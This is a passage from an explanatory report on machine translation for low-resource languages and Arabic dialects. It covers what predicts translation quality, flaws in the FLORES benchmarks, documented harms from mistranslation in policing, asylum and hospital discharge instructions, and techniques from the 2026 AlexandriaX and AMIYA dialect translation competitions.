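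But the amount of text doesn't fully explain translation quality. Alastruey and colleagues found that their model translated some languages well despite having fewer than 1,000 pairs for them, apparently because it had learned from a closely related language. It did badly on a few languages with over a million pairs, which the researchers attribute to poor or narrow data and to rare scripts.

In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) compared closeness with social and economic factors. They tested Google's translation model, NLLB and the academic system OpusMT on 30 dialects of seven languages. They expressed each dialect's BLEU score as a percentage of the score for that language's best-performing dialect. The table shows how strongly this percentage correlated with each factor, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship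 and 0 is none.

| Factor | English into dialect | Dialect into English |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary with the best-performing dialect | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Wealth per person | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Total wealth | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Number of people | 0.04 | −0.13 |
| Human Development Index | −0.06 | −0.03 |

For translation into English, shared vocabulary on its own accounts for about 48% of the variation in quality, and wealth per person for about 10%, calculated by squaring each factor's correlation with quality. The researchers write that wealth per person had no effect on translation, but their table marks its correlation of 0.31 as statistically significant. The other three social and economic factors had no significant correlation with translation quality.

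These results are less general than they appear. Sixteen of the 30 dialects are Arabic, so the results partly repeat the Arabic pattern rather than show whether it holds for other languages. The wealth figures are national averages, which don't show poor regions within rich countries, and the researchers had to leave some dialects out of the wealth comparisons.

Kantharuban and colleagues examined each factor separately, so their correlations can't show which ones would survive if the others were held constant. Experiments that change one factor at a time help to fill this gap:

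- **Amount of text.** Kantharuban and colleagues fine-tuned systems on increasing amounts of dialect text, and scores generally rose. However, the same Malay dialect data helped OpusMT much more than NLLB. Low German data improved translation into English but hardly helped translation into Low German.
- **Closeness.** The experiment by Shaham and colleagues with French and Chinese showed that a related language helps more than an unrelated one, but mainly when data is scarce.
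- **Script.** The lower scores that Khan and Akter found for Roman Urdu could come from its script or from its lack of a standard spelling. Manipuri, a language of north-eastern India, could provide a cleaner comparison. According to *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026), an annual translation competition now includes it in both Bengali and Meitei script.

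Nobody can run such an experiment on wealth or the number of speakers. Both probably affect translation mostly through the amount of text available, since richer countries and larger populations can publish more. The round-trip results suggest that neither is enough alone for good translation. Gemma passed only 61.5% of texts on the chain with Icelandic and Lithuanian, whose speakers are relatively wealthy, but 90% on the chain with Hindi and Bengali. Hausa and Amharic have tens of millions of speakers each, yet results on their chain were worse than on most others.

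The evidence is therefore strongest that translation quality depends on the amount of text available and on a language's closeness to a well-served one. Closeness matters most when text is scarce. Script probably has its own effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. There is little evidence that wealth or population would matter much between two languages with equally good data.

### Problems with the FLORES tests

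Many claims about low-resource translation rely on FLORES, a family of test sets that Meta expanded for NLLB. FLORES-101 contains 3,001 English sentences with professional translations into 101 languages. Later versions cover more than 200, and the current one is FLORES+. The English sentences come from Wikimedia's news, travel and children's book sites.

In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked a native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 translations. A critical error is one that makes a translation incomprehensible or loses its essential meaning.

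| Language | Correct translations out of 50 | Translations with critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 |
| South Azerbaijani (Iran) | 12 | 1 |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 |

The most common errors in South Azerbaijani were minor spelling mistakes, often a missing invisible character that separates letters. The Jinghpaw errors are more serious. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, someone tells people to organise the houses blocking the way. A system that translated the English correctly would lose points for not matching this version.

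Only one person checked each language, so another speaker might have been more lenient, particularly about style. A more lenient checker would probably still have judged the Jinghpaw set poor, because 22 of its 50 sentences contained mistranslations and 20 left out information.

Even a good translator would struggle with some of the content. The Jinghpaw speaker knew of no accepted term for a "net point" in tennis or a "pit stop" in motor racing. Jinghpaw also has no word for the season "spring", because the region where people speak it doesn't have four seasons. The Japanese translations consistently use a polite style that is unusual in written news. Both the subject matter and this polite style differ from the messages that people exchange with family.

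Starting from English also affects tests of translation into English. When researchers use FLORES to test translation from Jinghpaw, the source sentences are translations from English. They may follow English sentence structure, which would make them easier to turn back into English than sentences originally written in Jinghpaw.

Taguchi and colleagues tested this mismatch by fine-tuning a small version of NLLB on Jinghpaw stories, dictionary examples and filtered web data. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English.

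| Test | Original NLLB | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Traditional stories and other narratives | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Dialogues from a textbook | 17.4 | 23.4 |

The training improved the model on both sets of more natural Jinghpaw, but a developer who looked only at FLORES+ would conclude that it had ruined the model. The gain on narratives isn't surprising, because the training data included narratives from the same collection. The dialogues are better evidence, but there are only 222 of them, and the linguist who compiled them also compiled the stories and the dictionary.

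Another of the paper's criticisms is less convincing. The researchers made fake translations by copying only the names from each English sentence and adding the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid BLEU's penalty for short output. They consider the average BLEU score of 0.29 evidence that FLORES+ rewards copying, but that score is close to zero on the 0-to-100 scale they use for their other results.

Newer tests address several of these problems. For *BOUQuET*, Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025) had people write the original sentences in languages other than English, covering more subjects and levels of formality than earlier tests. Translators can then work from a language they know well, such as Spanish when translating into a Mayan language. By 2026 the collection covered 275 languages. The 2026 general test at WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, uses whole documents from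 four domains, so systems also have to handle context.

The choice of test can change how well a system seems to serve small languages. For languages with 40,000 to 1 million translated pairs, NLLB averages 50.9 into English on FLORES+ and 32.1 on BOUQuET. The two tests use different sentences and cover different languages. Meta built FLORES-200 around the languages that NLLB supports, while BOUQuET includes many that it doesn't. An average on FLORES+ therefore leaves out many of the languages on which NLLB is most likely to fail.

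The two tests agree more closely on which systems are best. Meta's new models lead on both, and NLLB scores higher overall than every non-Meta system that Alastruey and colleagues tested. FLORES+ is still useful for comparing systems across many languages, but a score for a single language means little until a speaker of that language has checked the reference translations.

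## What mistranslation does to speakers

A mistranslation does harm when somebody acts on it. The harm depends on who uses the translation, what they decide, and whether anyone involved can read both languages, so a low test score for a language doesn't show that its speakers have been harmed. Health researchers have counted errors in several languages, but most of what is known about asylum comes from translators' accounts of individual cases.

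### An arrest over a greeting

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook, holding a coffee and a cigarette beside a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. Facebook's software translated his Arabic caption, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Police arrested him on suspicion of incitement and realised their mistake only while questioning him, as Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*.

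The police confirmed that they arrested the man by mistake and released him. Other details, including the claim that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, come from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. According to *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), which is based on AFP's interview with a police spokeswoman, the police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account. Facebook admitted the translation error and apologised to the man and his family in a statement to Gizmodo, reported in *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*.

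According to most reports, he wrote "good morning", but the usual Arabic phrase does not resemble a threat. Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, read the caption in a screenshot as the single word يصبحهم. It literally means "may He make them spend the morning", and seems to be short for a colloquial wish that God give people a good morning.

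Facebook didn't explain the error in its statement, but the commenters suggested three possible causes. Changing one letter gives يذبحهم ("he slaughters them"), and leaving one out gives يصبهم, which can mean "hurt them". Dictionaries also list "to attack in the morning" as a sense of the original verb, though people don't use it in everyday speech. Any of these mistakes would be more likely if the software had been trained on little colloquial Arabic.

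Facebook offers translations to people who can't read a post, so the post's author has little reason to look at them. The worker probably had no chance to object until the police questioned him, and they held him for several hours. An Arabic speaker could have corrected the officers in a moment. Context often helps readers notice a bad translation, but the photograph made this one more believable because attackers had used bulldozers before.

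*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a professional interpreter's blog, describes two Spanish-speaking drivers in the United States who contested a translation in court. In 2017, a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask one of them for permission to search his car. The program produced *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The driver agreed and the trooper found drugs, but a federal court excluded the evidence because the driver hadn't clearly consented to a search. A Pennsylvania appeals court upheld a similar decision in 2021.

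The Kansas driver's case involved Spanish, one of the best-supported languages, so high average quality doesn't rule out a mistake in the one sentence that matters. Professional interpreters later examined the exchange and one testified about it, an advantage most people lack.

### Asylum statements that don't match

An asylum seeker usually has to tell the same story several times, in writing and in interviews. Officials may treat a difference between the versions as a sign of lying, so a translation error can damage the applicant's credibility.

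In *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, Deck describes a Pashto-speaking refugee who said in interviews that she had gone through a particular event alone. Her written application seemed to mention other people, and a US court denied her claim because the two accounts didn't match. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 532* attributes the discrepancy to a translation tool that allegedly changed "I" to "we".

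This account comes from Uma Mirkhail, a translator who worked with the refugee. It is plausible but less well established than the arrest. According to the database, an agency, not a court, denied the claim, and the tool's developer is unknown. If the account is right, the translation error led to the denial. An applicant who can't read English can't check an English statement before submitting it.

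The same kind of error may affect many other cases, but nobody has measured how many. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) cites a translator at Respond Crisis Translation, a group that has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications. He estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. That is one person's estimate, and a crisis translation group probably sees more troubled cases than average.

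Koren also described lawyers who missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. This is evidence that relying on an app is dangerous, but the cause wasn't a mistranslation.

Official text can be wrong too. A representative of Koren's group told PBS in 2023 that it had received reports of mistranslated Haitian Creole in CBP One, an app used at the US border. The same year, the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a message in Pashto that native speakers mocked as illegible, according to a news report stored in the AI Incident Database. The embassy deleted the message after the complaints, and it isn't clear whether a machine wrote it. Thousands of Pashto speakers could see that message, but an asylum application may be decided before any Pashto speaker reads it.

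Browning (2026) still lists faulty AI translations among the risks in asylum claims, visa applications and deportation proceedings. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown because it is unclear how much asylum officers themselves rely on machine translation in late 2026.

### Instructions for patients

The best measurements come from hospitals. Patients going home receive discharge instructions, which explain what medicines to take and when to seek help. In the United States, staff often write these in English, and some use Google Translate for patients who can't read English.

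For *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues asked 20 bilingual volunteers to explain translations of common instructions. The translations kept the original meaning in 94% of cases for Spanish, 82% for Chinese, 68% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. In one Armenian translation, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an "anti-tank missile", and in a Chinese one, Coumadin, a blood thinner, became soybeans.

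An inaccurate translation isn't always dangerous. Taira and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues in which professional translators found inaccuracies in 8% of Spanish and 19% of Chinese translations, but potential harm in only 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translations with those of a Microsoft system built only for translation. It used 34 real sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, divided into 148 sections. Professional translators rated both versions without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of sections with an error serious enough to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

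| Language | Machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation used "test tube" for a nasal feeding tube in an instruction to check the tube's position before each feeding. Another omitted the instruction to take rescue medication when symptoms got worse.

Each patient takes home a complete set of instructions, so the chance of receiving a serious error is higher than the share of sections that contain one. In Somali, 33 of the 34 machine-translated sets had at least one serious error, compared with 11 of the professionally translated sets. In Chinese, even 20 of the professionally translated sets had one. These counts include errors that would only delay care, and the sets varied greatly in length.

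Somali was also the only one of the four languages in which the hospital couldn't train the Microsoft system on its own translated documents, because the vendor hadn't enabled this. The training might not have helped much, since staff found that it improved only the Vietnamese translations.

The hospital had chosen a dedicated system partly because its managers feared an LLM would invent content. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM, GPT-4o, on 20 instructions from another children's hospital. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's Armenian averaged 2.4 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations, and its Somali was also poor. Its Arabic and Chinese were generally somewhat worse than the professional versions. Its Bengali scored 3.6, about the same as the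 professional version's 3.5, although Bengali is often classed as under-resourced.

Brewster and colleagues also had professional linguists correct GPT-4o's output. Correcting a text took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating one from scratch. In Armenian, the linguists spent 11.2 minutes per text, and the corrected texts scored 3.9, better than the professional translations. In Somali, they spent only 3.9 minutes, and raters judged the corrected texts less complete and less fluent than the professional translations. GPT-4o's Somali needed a lot of correction, so the short editing time may mean that the linguists trusted it too much, though the study didn't test this.

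### Conflicting results in 2026

Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, found no significant gap between well-resourced and low-resource languages. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages and back into English. They then used LaBSE, an automatic measure on which 1 is a perfect match, to score how close the result was in meaning to the original. The average score was 0.952 for Tagalog and Haitian Creole, and 0.948 for Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese.

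This is encouraging, particularly for Haitian Creole, where ChatGPT and Google Translate were clearly worse than professionals in a 2024 study summarised in *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions*. But Anyaegbuna and colleagues relied on automatic scores, which may hardly change when a long document contains one wrong dose, and they didn't have bilingual readers look for dangerous mistakes.

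The measure also seems to reward literal translation. Professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94 when translated back, while Claude's scored 0.987, but this is weak evidence that Claude is safer than a professional. COMET, which compared the models' output directly with professional translations, did find a significant gap between the well-resourced languages, which averaged 0.879, and the low-resource ones, which averaged 0.837. However, COMET may be less reliable in languages with little data. The newest LLMs probably convey the content of edited medical documents in all eight languages, but their rate of harmful errors is still unknown.

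Speech gave much worse results. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) took 14 passages from doctors' conversations with patients, leaving in the "ah" and "um". An investigator read them aloud to Google Translate, and trained interpreters translated recordings of the same passages. Other translators put both sets of translations back into English, and a clinician judged which mistakes were medically important.

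| Language | Google Translate, clinically wrong passages out of 14 | Interpreter, clinically wrong passages out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

In one passage, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "if you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who followed the mistranslation might skip the medicine on days they should take it.

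The study used only 14 passages per language, so the exact rates are uncertain, and translating back into English may have added mistakes. It also treats Arabic as a single language, so it can't show how much a patient's dialect matters. Its software, type of language and scoring differ from those used by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain why the results disagree. The test on real speech is the better guide for a conversation with a doctor.

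Carreras Tartak (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet accurately translated 100 sets of emergency instructions into Spanish. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found potentially harmful errors by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot in Albanian and Portuguese, but none by ChatGPT-4. The study used only four sets of instructions and the versions of the tools available in September 2024.

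In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 50 radiologists to rate translations of five reports into MSA. Gemini averaged 3.73 out of 5, DeepSeek 3.54, and ChatGPT (running GPT-5) 3.03. None of the 15 translations confused the left breast with the right. Because the raters were specialists judging formal Arabic, the scores don't show how well a patient with little schooling in MSA would understand the translations.

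### Why users miss the errors

If a translation omits a warning that a doctor wrote in English, a patient who reads only Somali can't tell that it is missing, because the patient doesn't know what the doctor meant to say. The doctor can't read the translation, so they won't notice the omission either.

Modern systems make this harder because they write smoothly even when they mistranslate, so readers can't rely on broken grammar to spot errors. "If you don't have a headache every morning" is grammatical and about the right subject, so a patient has little reason to question it.

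Patients can notice some mistranslations. In the Seattle study, the machine-translated Somali scored only 2.08 out of 5 for fluency, so many patients would have seen that something was wrong. Jue describes a small test at Harborview Medical Center, also in Seattle, in which translators received output from ChatGPT and Google Translate without the English originals. In Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, they found nonsensical phrases and invented words. A patient might notice these too, but would still not know the correct instruction, and the doctor would see nothing wrong.

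The danger of unnoticed errors may therefore grow for a while as a language becomes better supported. The system makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain look more like good translations, and users have learned to trust the system. No study here measured this effect directly, but Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live consultations in which health professionals said they achieved their goals in over 80% of cases but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%.

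Translating the output back into the original language can expose errors. When someone put the Kansas trooper's Spanish question back through Google Translate, it returned "Can I find the car?" But a program can make the same mistake in both directions, or produce the intended meaning from a faulty translation, which hides the error.

### Moderation of Arabic dialects

A translation error affects content moderation only if a moderator or program works from a translated version of the post. Social media companies can also misjudge a post without translating it. A classifier that predicts from the original text whether a post breaks a rule, such as a ban on promoting terrorism, can mislabel a prayer as a threat, and human moderators can misread an unfamiliar dialect.

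The available evidence on Maghrebi Arabic concerns classification and misreading. For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed 14 moderators, company employees and digital rights advocates, and surveyed 111 users in Tunisia, Morocco and Algeria. Moderators for TikTok and Meta said they had to judge posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect, and that this often caused errors. The word قرعة, for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. One TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had 20 seconds to a minute to decide on each.

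Automatic systems screen posts first, and they have similar weaknesses. Researchers told Elswah that the training data contained too little Arabizi and code-switching, and that companies had people who didn't speak Maghrebi dialects label examples. A classifier trained on those labels will repeat the labelers' misunderstandings.

About 40% of surveyed users said a platform had removed or restricted their posts. Content creators said Instagram immediately hid comments containing *Allah Akbar* ("God is the greatest"), a phrase people use in prayer and to express joy but that can also appear in terrorist material. About half of the users who had reported others' posts were dissatisfied with the response and said the offending material stayed online.

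These figures don't measure how often moderators or software misunderstood a dialect. The sample was small, and many users blamed political bias, especially over posts about Gaza. A platform can also understand a post correctly and still remove it because its policy is too broad.

Unlike the patient or the asylum seeker, the author of a removed post knows what the original said, but has difficulty finding out why the platform removed it and getting someone to reconsider. Platforms sometimes reduce a post's visibility without telling its author. Some users ask civil society groups to contact the company for them, but even these groups may wait months for an answer.

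Others change their spelling to escape detection, for instance by removing the dots from Arabic letters or replacing letters with numerals. Companies then retrain their software to recognise the new forms. Arabizi uses numerals as ordinary letters, so a system trained to treat them as a sign of evasion could wrongly flag innocent messages, though Elswah doesn't report a case of this.

### When an imperfect translation is better than none

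The alternative to machine translation is often no translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, reports evidence that any language assistance improves understanding and adherence to treatment compared with improvised efforts. Patients often find imperfect machine interpreting reassuring, but they can feel reassured without having understood.

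An imperfect translation is most useful when a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. If a program turns "I'm at the airport" into "I'm in the rain", the reader can ask what the sender meant. Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automatic translation might suit low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, but only in languages where the system has met strict standards. Imperfect translation can also help a lawyer or aid worker decide which documents a human translator should read first.

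A machine translation can do more harm than no translation when someone has to act on the text and can't check it. A Somali speaker given a page in English knows they can't read it and can ask for help, but given a machine translation, they may follow a wrong instruction. In the Seattle study, nearly every Somali section had a serious error. Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English text, having an interpreter explain it and asking the patient to repeat the instructions. For Spanish, the machine did about as well as professionals, so refusing to use it could leave many patients with nothing they can read.

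A machine translation can also replace better help that is already available. In the Pennsylvania case, the trooper had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his vehicle but used Google Translate on his phone instead.

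## Methods for narrowing the gap

Many of these errors would be rarer if models had been trained on more translations by people who speak the language. The 2026 AlexandriaX competition tested how much such data can improve translation from English into 13 Arabic dialects. *The First Shared Task on Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation* (El Mekki, Elmadany et al., 2026) describes the competition's rules and results.

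Teams in the limited track could use models with at most 5 billion parameters and train them only on the Alexandria dialogues, which speakers from each country had translated. The open track allowed any data and any model. The organisers tested every system on 14,459 new turns and kept the human translations of those turns private.

The table gives spBLEU scores. The baseline is NileChat (not Nile-Chat), a 3-billion-parameter model for Arabic dialects that the organisers had fine-tuned on the Alexandria data. A team from the Saudi company Thakaa won both tracks.

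| Dialect | Training turns supplied | Baseline | Winner, limited track | Winner, open track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 6,071 | 29.34 | 39.75 | 42.92 |
| Jordanian | 5,501 | 27.61 | 36.17 | 38.80 |
| Omani | 6,280 | 20.33 | 35.51 | 38.10 |
| Egyptian | 3,108 | 26.22 | 33.07 | 37.54 |
| Saudi | 8,470 | 25.22 | 32.86 | 36.95 |
| Palestinian | 14,933 | 24.27 | 33.22 | 36.04 |
| Lebanese | 8,906 | 24.34 | 32.44 | 35.75 |
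| Tunisian | 2,034 | 19.65 | 29.41 | 33.16 |
| Sudanese | 0 | 18.47 | 28.17 | 30.32 |
| Libyan | 0 | 18.18 | 26.72 | 29.45 |
| Yemeni | 3,089 | 16.73 | 26.37 | 28.57 |
| Moroccan | 2,573 | 14.97 | 24.14 | 27.57 |
| Mauritanian | 5,515 | 9.83 | 17.67 | 20.18 |
| Average | | 21.17 | 30.42 | 33.49 |

The open-track winner beat the baseline by more than 10 points in every dialect. The gap between Syrian and Mauritanian narrowed in relative terms, with the Mauritanian score rising from 34% to 47% of the Syrian one, but widened in absolute terms, from 19.5 to 22.7 points. The gap between Egyptian and Moroccan narrowed slightly, from 11.3 to 10.0 points.

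Jordanian and Mauritanian had almost the same number of turns, yet the Jordanian score is nearly twice as high, so the amount of training data supplied doesn't explain the ranking. The ranking probably depends more on how well the models already handled each dialect and how much translators of the same dialect differ in word choice.

### Fine-tuning on commissioned translations

Fine-tuning brought the largest gains. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning, testing them on 12,250 practice turns in the 11 dialects that had training data. NileChat scored 13.11 without fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned version scored 29.86. A small Gemma 4 model rose from 23.49 to 32.99. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much more general commercial model that the team prompted but did not fine-tune, scored 24.04.

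Part of these gains came from a better way of searching for the translation. The simplest method picks the most probable token at each step and can't change earlier choices. Beam search keeps several unfinished translations and drops the least probable as it goes. With one fine-tuned NileChat model, the simplest method scored 26.69, while beam search scored 30.38 with four candidates and 30.47 with eight. The team also trained the same model three times with different random settings and averaged the resulting parameters. The three models scored about 30.45 each, and the averaged model scored 30.97 with no extra computation needed to translate.

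Fine-tuning can take very little computation. Alkhder, Pasa and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026*, trained NileChat in about an hour on a single graphics processor. They used 2,500 turns per dialect, which was about a third of the available data, and they used the simple search. But their system scored 20.36, just below the baseline.

They also tested how much their model had learned about spelling. When they standardised the spelling of its output but not of the human translations, its spBLEU score fell from 20.80 to 15.49. The model had evidently picked up the Alexandria translators' spelling habits. Some of the gain from fine-tuning therefore comes from matching their spelling, which a Moroccan who spells differently wouldn't notice as an improvement.

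Fine-tuning also reduced drift towards MSA. In most dialects, the output of Alkhder and colleagues' system contained about as many MSA function words (small grammatical words such as "that" and "not") as the human translations did. The team checked 60 turns by hand and found 11 that confused dialect and MSA. Eight of these were in Libyan, Sudanese or Mauritanian, and there was no training data for Libyan or Sudanese.

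The models used fewer foreign words than human translators did. Tunisian translators used Latin letters in 47.5% of turns, while Alkhder and colleagues' system did so in 32.3%. This can affect the meaning as well as the style. In *Rosetta at AlexandriaX-2026*, Esmaeil, Rena and colleagues (2026) describe an Egyptian translator who kept the English word *scan* when translating "It's all scanned". Their model wrote اتمسح, which an Egyptian could easily read as "deleted".

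### Data in the right dialect

The training data contained no Libyan or Sudanese, but the organisers had released a public test set that included both. Alamr and colleagues used it to train a separate add-on for these two dialects. The add-on raised the Libyan score from 21.85 to 26.72 and the Sudanese score from 22.29 to 28.17, which lifted the average across all 13 dialects from 29.60 to 30.42.

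More training of any kind might have had the same effect, so the team trained one model with the Libyan and Sudanese turns added and, as a control, another with the same number of turns repeated from the existing data.

| Training data | Libyan | Sudanese | Average of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 20.96 | 21.44 | 30.69 |
| With repeated turns | 20.89 | 21.80 | 30.51 |
| With Libyan and Sudanese turns | 26.79 | 27.81 | 30.63 |

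Repetition had almost no effect, while the new turns raised each dialect's score by about 6 points and barely affected the others. The public test set has 14,442 turns for 13 dialects, or about 1,100 per dialect. At 13 words per turn, that is around 14,000 words of English, which a few people could translate and check in weeks. Translating a set of this size is probably the best-supported option for a dialect with no data.

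However, the new turns came from the same collection as the final test, and older data from other collections was much less useful. Esmaeil and colleagues trained NileChat on 85,301 sentences from two earlier dialect collections, MADAR and PADIC, before training it on Alexandria. The model's average score fell from 26.10 to 25.09. Only Libyan and Moroccan improved, by less than half a point each. Sudanese, for which MADAR supplied 1,600 sentences, fell from 21.59 to 20.49.

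MADAR's short travel sentences may be poor preparation for dialogues about farming or legal matters. The team had also produced the English side of the pairs by translating the MSA versions with NLLB, so some pairs probably didn't match. Another team, LahjaMT, used outside data only for Libyan and Sudanese, and its scores in those dialects rose by 1.4 and 1.7 points. Outside data seems safer for filling specific gaps in the training data than as a general supplement.

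### Context and local varieties

Earlier turns of a conversation can show what "it" refers to or whether the speakers are being formal, but giving Alkhder and colleagues' system human translations of those turns raised its score only from 21.41 to 21.62. When the system used its own earlier translations, which are all that a real system would have, it scored 20.56 and did worse than with no history in all 13 dialects.

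The model was trained on correct conversation histories but then had to work from histories containing errors, so one mistake could affect its translations for several turns. Other teams handled this better. Jon and Bojar, who came second in the open track, translated each conversation as a whole and gained about 0.7 points of chrF++ on practice data. Alamr and colleagues gained 0.17 points of spBLEU by giving their model its own earlier output as history.

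Naming the local variety in the prompt helped much more. The Alexandria training data includes labels for whether an Omani turn is in the variety of Al-Wafi, Rustaq or Sur, which use different words for common meanings such as "want". Alamr and colleagues trained a model on these labels. The model scored 28.53 on practice data when the prompt specified only "Omani Arabic" and 34.10 when it specified the right variety.

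The competition's test data generally named only the country, but the team worked out the variety from patterns in the conversations' identification codes. This raised the score by about 7.5 points in Omani and by almost nothing in countries with a single labelled variety. Thakaa beat Jon and Bojar by 0.99 points on average, but about two-thirds of that lead came from Omani, and Jon and Bojar scored higher in Egyptian, Jordanian, Libyan, Moroccan and Sudanese. A translation app has no such codes, but it could ask its users where they are from.

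### Choosing among candidate translations

The winning open system produced 11 translations of every turn, using different models and prompts, and chose the one that agreed best with the others. The method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, rests on the idea that good translations of a sentence tend to resemble one another, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. If $C$ is the set of translations that the system may return, and $H_y$ contains all the distinct translations except $y$, the system chooses

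$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in C}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{|H_y|} \sum_{r \in H_y} \text{spBLEU}(y, r).$$

Suppose there are three candidate translations, A, B and C. A and B have a similarity of 60, A and C of 50, and B and C of 20. A's average similarity to the other two is 55, B's is 40 and C's is 35, so the system returns A without needing a human translation for comparison.

Alamr and colleagues chose the final translation only from the outputs of their four fine-tuned systems. They used the other seven translations, six of them from prompted GPT and Gemini models, only as evidence for making that choice.

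| Method | Average spBLEU |
|---|---|
| Best single system | 32.23 |
| Best single system for each dialect, chosen with hindsight | 32.67 |
| Agreement among the four fine-tuned systems | 33.09 |
| Agreement among all 11, any of which could be returned | 33.30 |
| Agreement among all 11, with only the four returnable | 33.49 |

Most of the gain came from comparing the four systems with each other. Other teams had similar results with a single model. Jon and Bojar raised their score from 31.42 to 32.47 with 48 candidates, and a team from Alexandria University raised theirs from 25.52 to 26.48 with 50.

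The team used spBLEU both to choose translations and to measure the result, which favours the method somewhat. When they chose by chrF++ instead, spBLEU was 33.04, still above any single system. Choosing by COMET reduced it to 32.03, as expected, since COMET favours MSA. Choosing by agreement has a similar weakness. If most candidates drift into MSA or mistranslate the same idiom, the method will reject the correct one. The method also multiplies the computation needed, because the system generates many translations for each one it delivers.

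Alamr and colleagues report no full human evaluation for any of these gains in AlexandriaX. They acknowledge that a higher score may mean more authentic dialect or just closer agreement with one translator's wording.

### Training models to write in dialect

Another competition, AMIYA 2026, scored models directly on whether they wrote in the requested dialect. Its dialect score multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1: ALDi, which measures how far a text is from MSA, and a classifier's score for the requested dialect. A strongly dialectal text with an ALDi of 0.8 would get 0.4 if the classifier's score for the requested dialect was 0.5.

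Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, adapted an 8-billion-parameter version of Jais 2. They fine-tuned one copy on plain Moroccan text and another on English–Moroccan pairs, then merged the two. Finally, they generated 20 answers to each prompt with the merged model and kept the one with the highest dialect score.

| Moroccan model | Dialect score | chrF++ in translation |
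|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 31 |
| Trained on Moroccan text | 0.44 | 33 |
| Trained on translated pairs | 0.26 | 42 |
| Merged | 0.38 | 44 |
| Merged, most dialectal of 20 answers | 0.51 | 40 |

Training on plain text mostly made the model sound more Moroccan, while translated pairs mostly helped it keep the meaning. Merging preserved much of both abilities. The last step made the output more dialectal but less similar to the human translations. Its dialect score is partly circular because the program used the same score to choose the output. Human judges provide some independent support, as they rated the Moroccan system the most fluent in the competition.

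A high dialect score does not show that a translation is accurate. In the same study, a small Llama model trained on Syrian wrote convincing Syrian that apparently had little to do with the English. It scored higher than Jais 2 on dialect (0.78 against 0.33) but much lower on chrF++ for translation into Syrian (14 against 43).

### Back-translation

Back-translation makes training pairs from text that nobody has translated. To teach a model to write Odia, a language of eastern India, a developer takes a genuine Odia sentence $m$ and has the model translate it into English, however badly. Training then runs in the opposite direction: the model sees its own English, $\hat{s}$, and learns to produce the original Odia by raising

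$$\log p(m \mid \hat{s}).$$

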